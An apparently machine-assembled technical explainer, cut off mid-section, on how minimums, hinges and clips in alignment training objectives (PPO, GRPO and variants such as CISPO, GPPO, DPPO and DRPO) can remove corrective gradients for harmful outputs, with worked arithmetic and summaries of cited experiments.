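# Clipping, hinges and switching objectives in AI alignment training: what they teach and what they leave uncorrected

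## How a minimum, a maximum or a clip decides what a model learns from

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already predicts text well so that it follows instructions, gives useful answers and avoids harmful ones. The training uses a number, either a loss or a reward. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly works out how this number depends on the model's parameters (the billions of weights that determine its output) and changes them slightly to lower the loss or raise the reward.

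Many of the formulas behind these numbers contain a gate, which is a minimum, maximum, hinge, clip, mask or threshold that switches a term on or off. For example, a formula might take the lower of two safety scores, or count harm only above some limit. Developers use gates because they can keep one batch of data from moving the model too far and can stop training on examples the model already handles. But a term that is switched off has no effect on the update. If that term would have made harmful answers less likely, the update lacks a corrective signal, meaning a gradient that lowers the probability of unwanted behaviour or raises that of a better alternative. A blind region is a set of outputs or situations in which unwanted behaviour gets no corrective signal from training. Whether a gate produces a blind region, and for how long, depends mostly on arithmetic.

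### Gradient descent and the selected term

Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. Gradient descent repeats one step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The loss on a batch is usually the average of the losses on its examples, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. An example with a zero gradient still counts in the denominator, so it shrinks the average gradient without changing its direction.

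Suppose the loss is the larger of two functions, $f = \max(f_1, f_2)$. *Subgradients*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd, states that, for convex functions, the gradient of $f$ is the gradient of the larger function alone wherever one is larger than the other. This is because a tiny change in the parameters leaves the larger function larger, so the maximum changes as that function does. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so if $f_1$ is 5.00, the gradient is the same whether $f_2$ is 4.99 or minus 100. The same reasoning holds for a minimum, whose gradient is that of the smaller function.

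The simplest useful case is the hinge $\max(0, 1 - x)$. Its value is 3 at $x = -2$ and 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, but its slope is $-1$ at both points. Once $x$ passes 1, the value and the slope are both zero. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2, starting at $x = 0.5$, therefore moves $x$ in equal steps to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and then stops.

Suppose training maximizes $\min(2x,\ 6 - x)$. At $x = 1$ the terms are 2 and 5, so the first is the minimum and the slope is $+2$. At $x = 3$ they are 6 and 3, so the second is the minimum and the slope is $-1$. If each step is 0.3 times the slope, $x$ goes from 1 to 1.6 and then to 2.2, past the crossing point at 2. It then falls to 1.9, rises to 2.5, and returns through 2.2 to 1.9, where the cycle repeats. Each term has no effect for a step or two, but it falls during those steps until it becomes the minimum and determines the next step.

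That self-correction depends on the direction of training. Consider a loss of $\min((x-1)^2, (x-5)^2)$, which training should make small. At $x = 2$ the terms are 1 and 9. The gradient is that of the first term, 2, and the second term's gradient of $-6$ disappears. Small steps take $x$ to 1, where the second term has grown to 16, and nothing will ever bring it back. So raising a minimum tends to return to whatever it has neglected, while lowering a minimum tends to abandon it. (For a maximum it is the other way round.)

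At an exact tie there is no single gradient. For a maximum of two convex functions, Boyd uses a set of subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch the function at that point and never rise above it. This set is the whole segment between the two gradients. For the hinge at $x = 1$, it contains every slope from $-1$ to 0. For the earlier concave minimum, the lines must never fall below the function, so any slope from $-1$ to 2 is allowed at $x = 2$.

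Software has to use one. According to *Autograd mechanics*, a page of its documentation, the machine-learning library PyTorch uses the subgradient of smallest size, which is zero for the hinge. When elements of a list tie, the gradient depends on which function the programmer calls. A reply in the forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim* explains that PyTorch's minimum over a whole array sends part of the gradient to every tied element, while the minimum along one dimension sends all of it to a single element. In the example above, an even split would give a slope of 0.5, and sending all of the gradient to one element would give either 2 or $-1$.

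The choice of slope at a tie almost never matters in exact arithmetic, but it can matter when numbers are rounded. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) tested the kink of $\max(0, x)$, where any slope between 0 and 1 is a valid subgradient and the main libraries use 0. It compared slopes of 0 and 1 on 1,000 random weight settings for a small digit-recognition network. The choice changed at least one computed gradient for 40% of the settings at 32-bit precision, for all of them at 16 bits and for none at 64 bits. But these networks have hundreds of kinks per example. A loss with one hinge per example should land on its kink far less often, so ties are probably a minor issue for alignment losses.

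*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) works out how gradients pass through a hard switch, where a program computes one branch if a condition holds and another if it fails. The chosen branch receives the whole gradient and the other branch receives zero. The condition itself also receives zero, because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump. This is harmless with a maximum, since the two branches are equal where they meet, but it can be a serious problem when the loss jumps. For example, if the loss is 10 whenever a harm score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, its slope is zero at 0.9 and also at 0.51, where a tiny reduction in the score would remove the entire penalty.

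The textbook's remedy is to replace the step with an S-shaped curve, called a soft gate, so that both branches count to some degree and the condition gets a non-zero gradient everywhere. The drawback is that the program must evaluate both branches. For the hinge, a common smooth version is $\log(1 + e^{1-x})$. Its slope is about $-0.38$ at $x = 1.5$, $-0.12$ at $x = 3$ and $-0.007$ at $x = 6$. The slope is never zero, but far above the threshold it may be too small to differ noticeably from the zero slope of a closed gate.

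### Policy gradients: learning from a score

Losses of this kind need a formula that connects the parameters to the score. Often there is none, because the model samples a response at random and a separate program or model scores the finished text. Reinforcement learning handles this case by treating the model as a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and maximising the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x, y)]$.

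Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the gradient from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. The reward enters only as a number. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that this type of estimator works with any scoring function, even a black-box simulator.

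A toy policy with one parameter, $\theta$, refuses a harmful request with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ and complies otherwise. The reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. At $p = 0.2$, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 for a refusal and $-0.2$ for compliance. Each sample contributes its reward times this gradient, so a refusal contributes $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, while compliance contributes $0 \times (-0.2) = 0$ even though it is the harmful outcome. The expected gradient is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

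Practical methods subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward $R$. The difference is the advantage, $A = R - b$, which measures how much better or worse than expected a response scored. With $b = 0.2$, the refusal's advantage is 0.8 and the compliance's is $-0.2$. The harmful sample now contributes $(-0.2) \times (-0.2) = +0.04$, a push towards refusing, even though its reward is zero. The baseline changes what each sample contributes, but the expected gradient is still 0.16, because a baseline that does not depend on the response changes only the noise.

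Generating responses is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. The policy then drifts away from the sampling policy, the earlier version that produced the responses. To correct for this, the objective weights each token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far. If a token had probability 0.20 at sampling and has 0.25 now, its ratio is 1.25. The gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ is $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which at a ratio of 1 is the ordinary policy gradient. Lambert notes that the ratio starts at 1 for each fresh batch and that one to four steps per batch is common practice. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), one of the standard algorithms, adds a clip that removes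 the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range.

PPO estimates its baseline with a second trained network. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops that network and compares responses with each other. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them, and computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its scores. Every token of response $i$ gets this advantage. Suppose two of eight responses are safe and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each safe response gets $+1.73$ and each unsafe one gets $-0.58$. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for rewards of 0 and 1, the first on-policy update equals the group's standard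 deviation times a contrast between the passing and failing responses. With $k$ passes among $G$ responses, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, it is 0.50 at an even split, 0.33 with a single pass, and zero when all eight pass or all eight fail.

### A gate in the loss and a gate in the reward

A gate has different effects in a differentiable loss and in a reward. In a loss, a closed gate removes the gradient directly, so an example past the threshold of a hinge contributes zero gradient regardless of the rest of the batch. In a reward, a gate only changes the reward's value. Training never differentiates through the gate, and the policy gradient is computed from the resulting value.

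Here are three responses to one prompt, with a reward equal to the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.17 |

All three responses produce a gradient. Response A loses probability on every token, including the ones that made it helpful, because the update cannot act on its safety score alone. Taking the minimum also discards the information about which score was low. A fourth response with helpfulness 0.3 and safety 1.0 would be unhelpful rather than unsafe, but it would also get a reward of 0.3 and therefore the same advantage as A.

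A jump also behaves differently in a loss than in a reward. The penalty of 10 for a harm score above 0.5 gave gradient descent no direction when it was part of the loss. As part of a reward, it works if the policy sometimes produces responses on each side of the threshold. Those above it receive 10 less reward than those below, so the update shifts probability toward the latter. Averaging over random samples smooths the step. But if every sampled response scores between 0.6 and 0.9 on harm, all of them get the same penalty, which creates no difference within the group for the update to use.

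A GRPO training run may compute advantages from a reward with a threshold and then use them in a loss with a clip, so either the threshold or the clip can block a correction.

### Four reasons for a zero signal

A sample can fail to teach anything for at least four reasons, and they have different consequences for safety.

- The sample already meets its requirement. In a hinge $\max(0, \beta - m)$, the margin $m$ might be the gap in score between a preferred and a rejected response, and a pair with $m > \beta$ drops out. Lizama (2020), in *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss*, studies a version for classifiers that raises $\beta$ each time all the examples satisfy it. In one three-point example, the easy point affects the gradient only while $\beta$ is zero, and the two hard points go on affecting it as $\beta$ rises. This kind of silence is harmless if the required margin was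 high enough to begin with.

- The gate cuts off a correction that the model still needs. Under a PPO clip with a lower limit of 0.8, a harmful token whose probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.39 has a ratio of 0.78. Its gradient is zero, and the model still produces it 39% of the time.

- The gate selected another term. At $x = 2$ in the earlier example, the ignored term had the larger loss and a gradient three times as steep.

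- All the compared samples scored the same. In GRPO every advantage is then zero, whether the whole group was safe or the whole group was harmful.

The last of these is common. Bay and Yearick give its probability as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a success rate of $p$, and estimate from one model's logged solve rates that 44% of 215,608 mathematics problems would yield no gradient with groups of eight. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect favourably, as a natural curriculum that concentrates training on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability. That is reasonable for mathematics, where a problem the model always fails may be too hard for now, but it seems much less reassuring for safety, because the prompts that always draw a harmful answer are the ones that most need correction.

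### Why a zero gradient may not last

A zero gradient on one sample at one step is weak evidence of a blind region, partly because examples share parameters. Take a linear model with weights $w = (0.6, 0.6)$ and a hinge that requires each example's score, the product of the weights and its features, to reach 1. Examples with features $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ both score 1.2, so neither contributes a gradient. A third, $(1, 0)$, scores only 0.6, so it alone determines the updates. Two steps at a learning rate of 0.2 change the weights to $(1.0, 0.6)$. The first example's score rises to 1.6 without any gradient of its own. The second's drops to 0.8, below the requirement, so it begins to contribute a gradient. Shared parameters can therefore help or hurt an example that has no gradient, but a hinge starts correcting the example if its score falls far enough. In a language model the interactions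 are far more complicated, and experiments are needed to find out whether a correction on one kind of harmful request carries over to another.

Other terms in the objective may also stay active. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are equal, the reward-driven part of GRPO's clipped objective has zero gradient everywhere, leaving only a separate KL penalty if the developers use one. That penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and pulls it back. It is a corrective signal only if the reference model behaved better. According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models now switch it off.

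Reinforcement learning keeps sampling fresh responses. If a clip blocks a correction in one batch, the correction can still happen in the next, where the ratio restarts at 1, as long as the unwanted token appears again with a negative advantage. Equal scores within a group also prevent correction, but this can be temporary too. If a model answers a certain prompt harmfully 5% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no harmful answer with probability $0.95^8$, about 66%. The chance that ten such groups in a row contain none is under 2%. If the model answers harmfully only once in a thousand times, that chance is 92%. Rare harms can therefore go uncorrected for a long time even when no gate in the loss is faulty. Training on a fixed set of responses does not draw new samples, so a closed gate reopens only if the parameters move.

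## The clipped objective of PPO

PPO's clip is probably the most common gate in reinforcement learning for language models, and GRPO uses the same one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) starts from the objective $\mathbb{E}[\rho_t A_t]$, which does not limit the ratio $\rho_t$. A token with an advantage of $+1$ contributes 1 to the objective at a ratio of 1 and 5 at a ratio of 5, so the objective keeps rewarding a higher ratio with each further step on the batch, even though the advantages were estimated under an older policy.

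PPO's clipped objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, $\varepsilon$. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares it with the unlimited objective on seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. A clip with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The unlimited objective averaged $-0.39$, because on one task it ended far below random behaviour. The best alternative tested, a KL penalty with an automatically adjusted weight, averaged 0.74.

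### Where the gradient is zero

The clipped objective, which training maximises, is

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function returns the ratio itself when it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise the nearer end of that range. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that the minimum reduces to a single cap:

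$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ A_t + \varepsilon |A_t|\big)$$

We can see this by multiplying the advantage into the clip, which then confines $\rho_t A_t$ to the range from $A_t - \varepsilon|A_t|$ to $A_t + \varepsilon|A_t|$. The lower end never affects the objective, because when $\rho_t A_t$ falls below it, the minimum is the unclipped term.

Each token's term starts at $A_t$, its value at a ratio of 1. The gate closes once the term has improved by more than $\varepsilon|A_t|$, and it never closes because the term has become worse. While the gate is open the gradient is the usual $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the pattern is:

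| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (token should become more likely) | Active | Active | Zero |
| Negative (token should become less likely) | Zero | Active | Active |

Suppose a token that opens a harmful answer has an advantage of $-1$. At a ratio of 0.9, both terms in the minimum are $-0.9$, and training keeps lowering the token's probability. At 0.7, the unclipped term is $-0.7$ and the clipped term is $-0.8$, so the minimum is the constant $-0.8$ and the gradient is zero. At 4, the terms are $-4$ and $-1.2$, so the minimum is the unclipped $-4$, and the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability is four times as large as at a ratio of 1.

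This last case is why PPO takes a minimum. A clip alone would return $-1.2$ for every ratio above 1.2, and a harmful token that had become four times as likely would get no correction from that batch. Such rises can happen because examples share parameters. Rewarding answers that begin with "Sure" on harmless prompts may raise the same opening on harmful ones. (Some training code adds an extra clip for negative advantages, which switches this correction off again at large ratios.)

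On fresh data every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect on the first update. Rounding errors aside, it therefore has no effect for developers who take a single step per batch, but many take more. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits each batch of 256 into mini-batches of 32 for its larger models, which gives eight updates. After seven updates, some tokens in the last mini-batch may already be past the limit without ever having contributed a gradient. A penalised token passes the limit only if its probability has dropped by more than a fifth, so updates on other examples must have already lowered it.

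The clip also applies to each token separately. In GRPO all tokens of a response share one advantage, but their ratios differ, so the clip usually removes the gradient from some tokens of a harmful response before others.

### Room to move in one batch

Because the ratio restarts at 1 with each batch, the clip limits how fast a correction proceeds more than how far it can go. Suppose a harmful opening token has a probability of 0.50. Its gradient disappears below 0.40 in the first batch, 0.32 in the second and 0.256 in the third. If every batch lowered the probability exactly to the limit, it would fall below 1% after 18 batches. In practice, a large step can overshoot the limit, which speeds up the correction, but the token also appears in fewer samples as it becomes rarer, which slows the correction down.

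Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that a fixed ratio limit leaves rare tokens very little room to rise, because it allows a change of at most $\varepsilon$ times the old probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.01 may rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 would hit the limit at 1.08, which no probability can reach, so its rise is unrestricted, and the same holds for every token that starts above 0.833. A wider limit doesn't fix this. In their example, a token at 0.08 may gain 0.016, and letting it gain 0.4 would take an $\varepsilon$ of about 5. The same $\varepsilon$ would let a token at 0.8 gain 4.0, twenty times the 0.2 that would take it to 1.

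This matters for safety when the rare token begins the better alternative. If a model refuses a certain harmful request 1% of the time, and the probability of the refusal's first word rises by the full 20% in each batch, the refusal rate takes 22 batches to pass 50%. With an upper limit of 1.28, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it takes 16. This higher limit is called Clip-Higher. At the start, sampling probably limits learning more than clipping does, since only about 8% of groups of eight responses would contain a refusal.

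In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics using GRPO with Clip-Higher. The tokens that lost their gradient to clipping mostly had probabilities below 0.15. When the researchers removed the limits for all tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the reward rose substantially faster.

They also removed one limit at a time. Without the upper limit, the probability of rare rewarded tokens could rise freely, but learning hardly sped up. Without the lower limit, training could keep lowering the probability of rare penalised tokens. Learning was much faster at first, then deteriorated as the policy's entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over tokens, and a collapse means that it almost always picks the same ones. Removing both limits worked best. The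 lower limit therefore does appear to slow learning, but removing it alone made training unstable.

### Reflective tokens and the methods that restored them

While training a large reasoning model, researchers at the Chinese company MiniMax found that GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning, and they used controlled comparisons to trace most of the problem to the clip. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark the points where reasoning changes course. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so a single update could push their ratios past the upper limit. The team made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, and these tokens stopped contributing to the gradient after the first. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, did not help enough.

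Their replacement, CISPO, clips the weight on the gradient and leaves the gradient itself in place:

$$\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_t)\big)\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here sg, for stop-gradient, means that the clipped ratio is treated as a constant when the gradient is computed. The logarithm always has a gradient, so no token drops out of the update. The team set only an upper limit on the ratio. In a test on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in half as many training steps.

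Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou proposed another method, GPPO, in *Klear-Reasoner*. They were concerned about penalised tokens as well as reflective ones. They argue that when a bad response's ratio falls below the lower limit, the model has to sample similar bad responses again before training can finish correcting them. GPPO keeps PPO's gradient where it is nonzero and elsewhere uses a fixed weight equal to the limit that the token has crossed.

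Largely the same team then made those weights adjustable in *CE-GPPO* (2025). The coefficient $\beta_1$ scales the gradient of penalised tokens below the lower limit and $\beta_2$ scales that of rewarded tokens above the upper one. Setting both to zero gives PPO. The table shows the factor that multiplies $A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under each method, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 (CISPO has only the upper one) and with $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$:

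| Method | Penalised token, ratio 0.7 | Penalised token, ratio 4 | Rewarded token, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| CISPO | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPPO | 0.8 | 4 | 1.2 |
| CE-GPPO | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 |

All three alternatives keep lowering the probability of a harmful token at a ratio of 0.7, where PPO would stop. But when a bad token has become much more likely, CISPO also weakens the correction that PPO's minimum preserves, from 4 to 1.2. Su and colleagues consider this a flaw and credit GPPO's better results partly to avoiding it. Their comparison consists of training curves on AIME 2024 and a programming test, where GPPO ended above both CISPO and GRPO with Clip-Higher. Their finished model's 90.5% on AIME 2024 reflects the whole training pipeline and a longer reasoning budget, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the clip.

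The experiments in *CE-GPPO* are more informative. The team trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem for up to 1,000 steps. These are the average percentages correct for the 7-billion model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 55.3 | 40.3 |
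| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 59.7 | 48.7 |
| CE-GPPO, $\beta_1 = 0.5$, $\beta_2 = 1$ | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| CE-GPPO, $\beta_1 = 0.75$, $\beta_2 = 1$ | 66.0 | 51.4 |

The two coefficients had opposite effects on entropy. Lowering a rare token's probability shifts most of the freed probability to tokens that are already common, so a large $\beta_1$ makes entropy fall faster. A large $\beta_2$ raises the probability of rare tokens and slows the fall. With $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the smaller model's entropy fell quickly and its scores soon got worse. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the larger model's entropy rose early in training with no clear gain in accuracy. The best runs restored half to three quarters of the penalised tokens' weight.

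This is some of the most direct evidence of the harm done by the lower gate, and it suggests that PPO discards useful corrections, but it comes entirely from mathematics. A wrong step in a proof and the opening of a harmful answer both get a negative advantage. In mathematics, developers need to keep some unlikely steps available for exploration, but they may want a rare harmful answer to vanish completely. The best $\beta_1$ could therefore be higher for safety training than for mathematics.

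CISPO's record is mixed. MiniMax used it to train a 456-billion-parameter model. In the *CE-GPPO* comparison, the smaller model's entropy and accuracy fell sharply late in training with CISPO, and it averaged 47.6 across five mathematics tests, against 54.9 with CE-GPPO. Qi and colleagues also saw CISPO collapse in several runs. When MiniMax lengthened its model's responses, the later parts of long outputs turned into garbled text. The team blamed large negative gradients, which had accumulated there because penalised responses lengthened faster than rewarded ones. It responded partly by lowering CISPO's upper limit.

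### Whether training should pull a token back

Once a token's probability ratio has passed the clip limit, PPO stops pushing it further but does nothing to bring it back. Liu notes that for a fixed negative advantage every ratio below 0.8 gives the same objective value, so the clip alone can't keep the ratio from drifting towards zero. It is usually restrained by something else, such as a KL penalty or advantages of both signs on the same token. Suppose "Sure" opens three responses to one prompt, two with an advantage of $+1$ and one with $-1$. While the ratio for "Sure" is between 0.8 and 1.2, the net gradient pushes it up. Above 1.2, only the penalised copy still has a gradient, so the ratio comes back down.

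When nothing of this kind restrains the ratio, there are two views of what training should do. CISPO and GPPO keep pushing in the original direction. Other methods reverse the push. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced one of them, SPO, which replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

This expression peaks at a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\varepsilon$ for a negative one. These are the same limits as in PPO, but here the gradient shrinks steadily as the ratio approaches the limit and changes sign beyond it.

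DPPO keeps a hard gate but bases it on a different quantity. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor guide to how much a policy has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, although the change is only about one percentage point. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 changes by 19 points, but its ratio of 0.808 is still within PPO's limits. The simplest version of DPPO therefore uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Once that change exceeds a threshold $\delta$, DPPO blocks any update that would increase it further.

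With $\delta = 0.15$, a token at 0.01 may rise to 0.16 under DPPO, instead of 0.012 under PPO. A penalised harmful token that starts at 0.10 can fall to zero in one batch under DPPO, because a drop of 0.10 is smaller than $\delta$. PPO would stop correcting it below 0.08. DPPO is stricter than PPO only for tokens that start above 0.75.

Yao and colleagues combined the two ideas in DRPO, which uses SPO's penalty with the absolute change in place of the ratio:

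$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

Each method multiplies the ordinary gradient $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by a weight. In the table below, $u$ is the distance of the ratio from 1 and $d$ is the absolute change in probability. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the update would move the token's probability further from its value at sampling and $-1$ if it would move it closer. The three examples are penalised tokens, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$.

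| Method | Weight | From 0.50 to 0.30 | From 0.010 to 0.005 | From 0.10 to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 if $s = 1$ and $u > \varepsilon$, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPO | $1 - s\,u/\varepsilon$ | −1 | −1.5 | 16 |
| DPPO | 0 if $s = 1$ and $d > \delta$, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DRPO | $1 - s\,d/\delta$ | −0.33 | 0.97 | 3 |

A negative weight means that training makes the penalised token more likely again. Yao and colleagues describe PPO as removing the gradient of a token that has left the allowed range "in a harmful direction", and they call the reversed gradient a corrective signal. By "harmful" they mean away from the sampling policy, and so harmful to the stability of training, rather than harmful in content. Safety training is meant to lower the probability of a token that opens a harmful answer, but in their terms that decrease is the harmful direction, and their correction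 raises the probability again.

The reversal is probably less harmful to safety than it sounds, because it only returns the token's probability to the edge of the range. The token keeps most of its reduction, and the next batch can lower its probability further. SPO is the more worrying of the two because it reverses on small absolute changes. In the middle example, it would raise a rare harmful token from 0.5% towards 0.8%, while DRPO would keep lowering that token at nearly full strength.

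Limiting updates on penalised tokens can keep training from collapsing. To find the cause of collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without any limit, training collapsed. The smallest restriction they found that prevented this was to block updates only on penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which were no more than 0.5% of all updates. A looser threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. They suggest that punishing a token to which the model assigns high probability can damage what it has learned.

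*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes a related mechanism. The gradient with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, has size $|A_t|\,\pi(1-\pi)/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. For a penalised token that starts at 0.90 and has an advantage of $-1$, this size is 0.10 at first and 0.21 when the probability reaches 0.75. The gradient keeps growing as the probability falls, until PPO's clip sets it to zero at 0.72. In supervised training on example answers, by contrast, the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its target.

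Safety training therefore faces a trade-off between correcting harmful behaviour quickly and keeping training stable. If a model almost always begins its answer to a certain request with a harmful token, quickly lowering that token's probability is the kind of update that destabilised these runs, so limiting the change per batch seems reasonable. The same evidence gives little reason to limit the change when the harmful token is already rare.

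Yao and colleagues tested DRPO against DPPO, SPO, GRPO and the unlimited objective in six settings. They used four models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, and trained one at three levels of numerical precision. They trained the models on mathematics and tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in every setting. GRPO and SPO often collapsed at low precision. The unlimited objective sometimes did very well, but its accuracy fell during training in three of the six settings, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17.

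The DRPO paper credits most of the method's advantage to the reversed gradient, because a variant that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's range did about as well. This is hard to accept because the gradient reverses only if the weight becomes negative, which can't happen at the stated settings. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the paper's formula keeps the weight between 0.92 and 1.08 at $\delta = 12.5$, and between 0.6 and 1.4 at the other value tried, 2.5. The experiments also used 12.5 for SPO, which can't reverse the gradient on a penalised token at that value either. The code may scale the penalty differently from the formula, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. A DPPO threshold of 0.6 also performed about as well as DRPO in one of the low-precision settings. The results therefore support DRPO as a training method but leave open whether pulling tokens back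 helps.

None of these experiments counted harmful answers. In the closest one, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPPO raised the score from a learned reward model faster than GRPO and to a higher final value, which may or may not mean that the model became safer.

### Clipping caused by rounding

Clipping can also remove a token's gradient when the policy has not changed. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. These programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Suppose the generating program gives a penalised token a probability of 0.0013 and the training program gives it 0.0010. The ratio is 0.77, below PPO's lower limit, so the token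 gets no gradient even on the first update. If the values were swapped, the ratio would be 1.3, and a rewarded token would get no gradient.

Qi and colleagues plotted these differences for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that the ratio varied widely for rare tokens, while the absolute difference stayed small. This matters because rare tokens are fairly common: in the same model, Yao and colleagues found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of all those sampled. DPPO is largely unaffected, since a difference of 0.0003 is far below a threshold of 0.15.

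These rounding errors vary from token to token and from batch to batch, so they are more likely to slow the correction of a rare harmful token than to prevent it. They can do more damage in other ways. MiniMax's reward did not grow until its researchers fixed a mismatch between the probabilities from its two programs. They traced the error to unusually large values in the model's output layer and computed that layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

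Another common approach is to recompute the old probabilities with the training program, so that the first ratios are 1 again. This removes the false clipping, but the limit then no longer applies to the distance from the policy that produced the responses. When Qi and colleagues made this change to an otherwise stable DPPO run, the mismatch between the two programs grew and training collapsed.

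## Dual clipping and the masking of penalised responses

When a penalised token has become more likely, the minimum in PPO's objective still allows a correction, which grows as the token's probability rises. Several training systems limit or remove this correction because their developers think very large probability ratios threaten stability. Most of these restrictions apply only to responses with negative advantages, which in safety training include the harmful ones.

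### A floor under the penalty

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced dual clipping while training agents to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. For a negative advantage, they replace PPO's term with

$$\max\big(\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t),\ c\,A_t\big), \qquad c > 1$$

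They leave the term for positive advantages as it was, and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and $c$ to 3.

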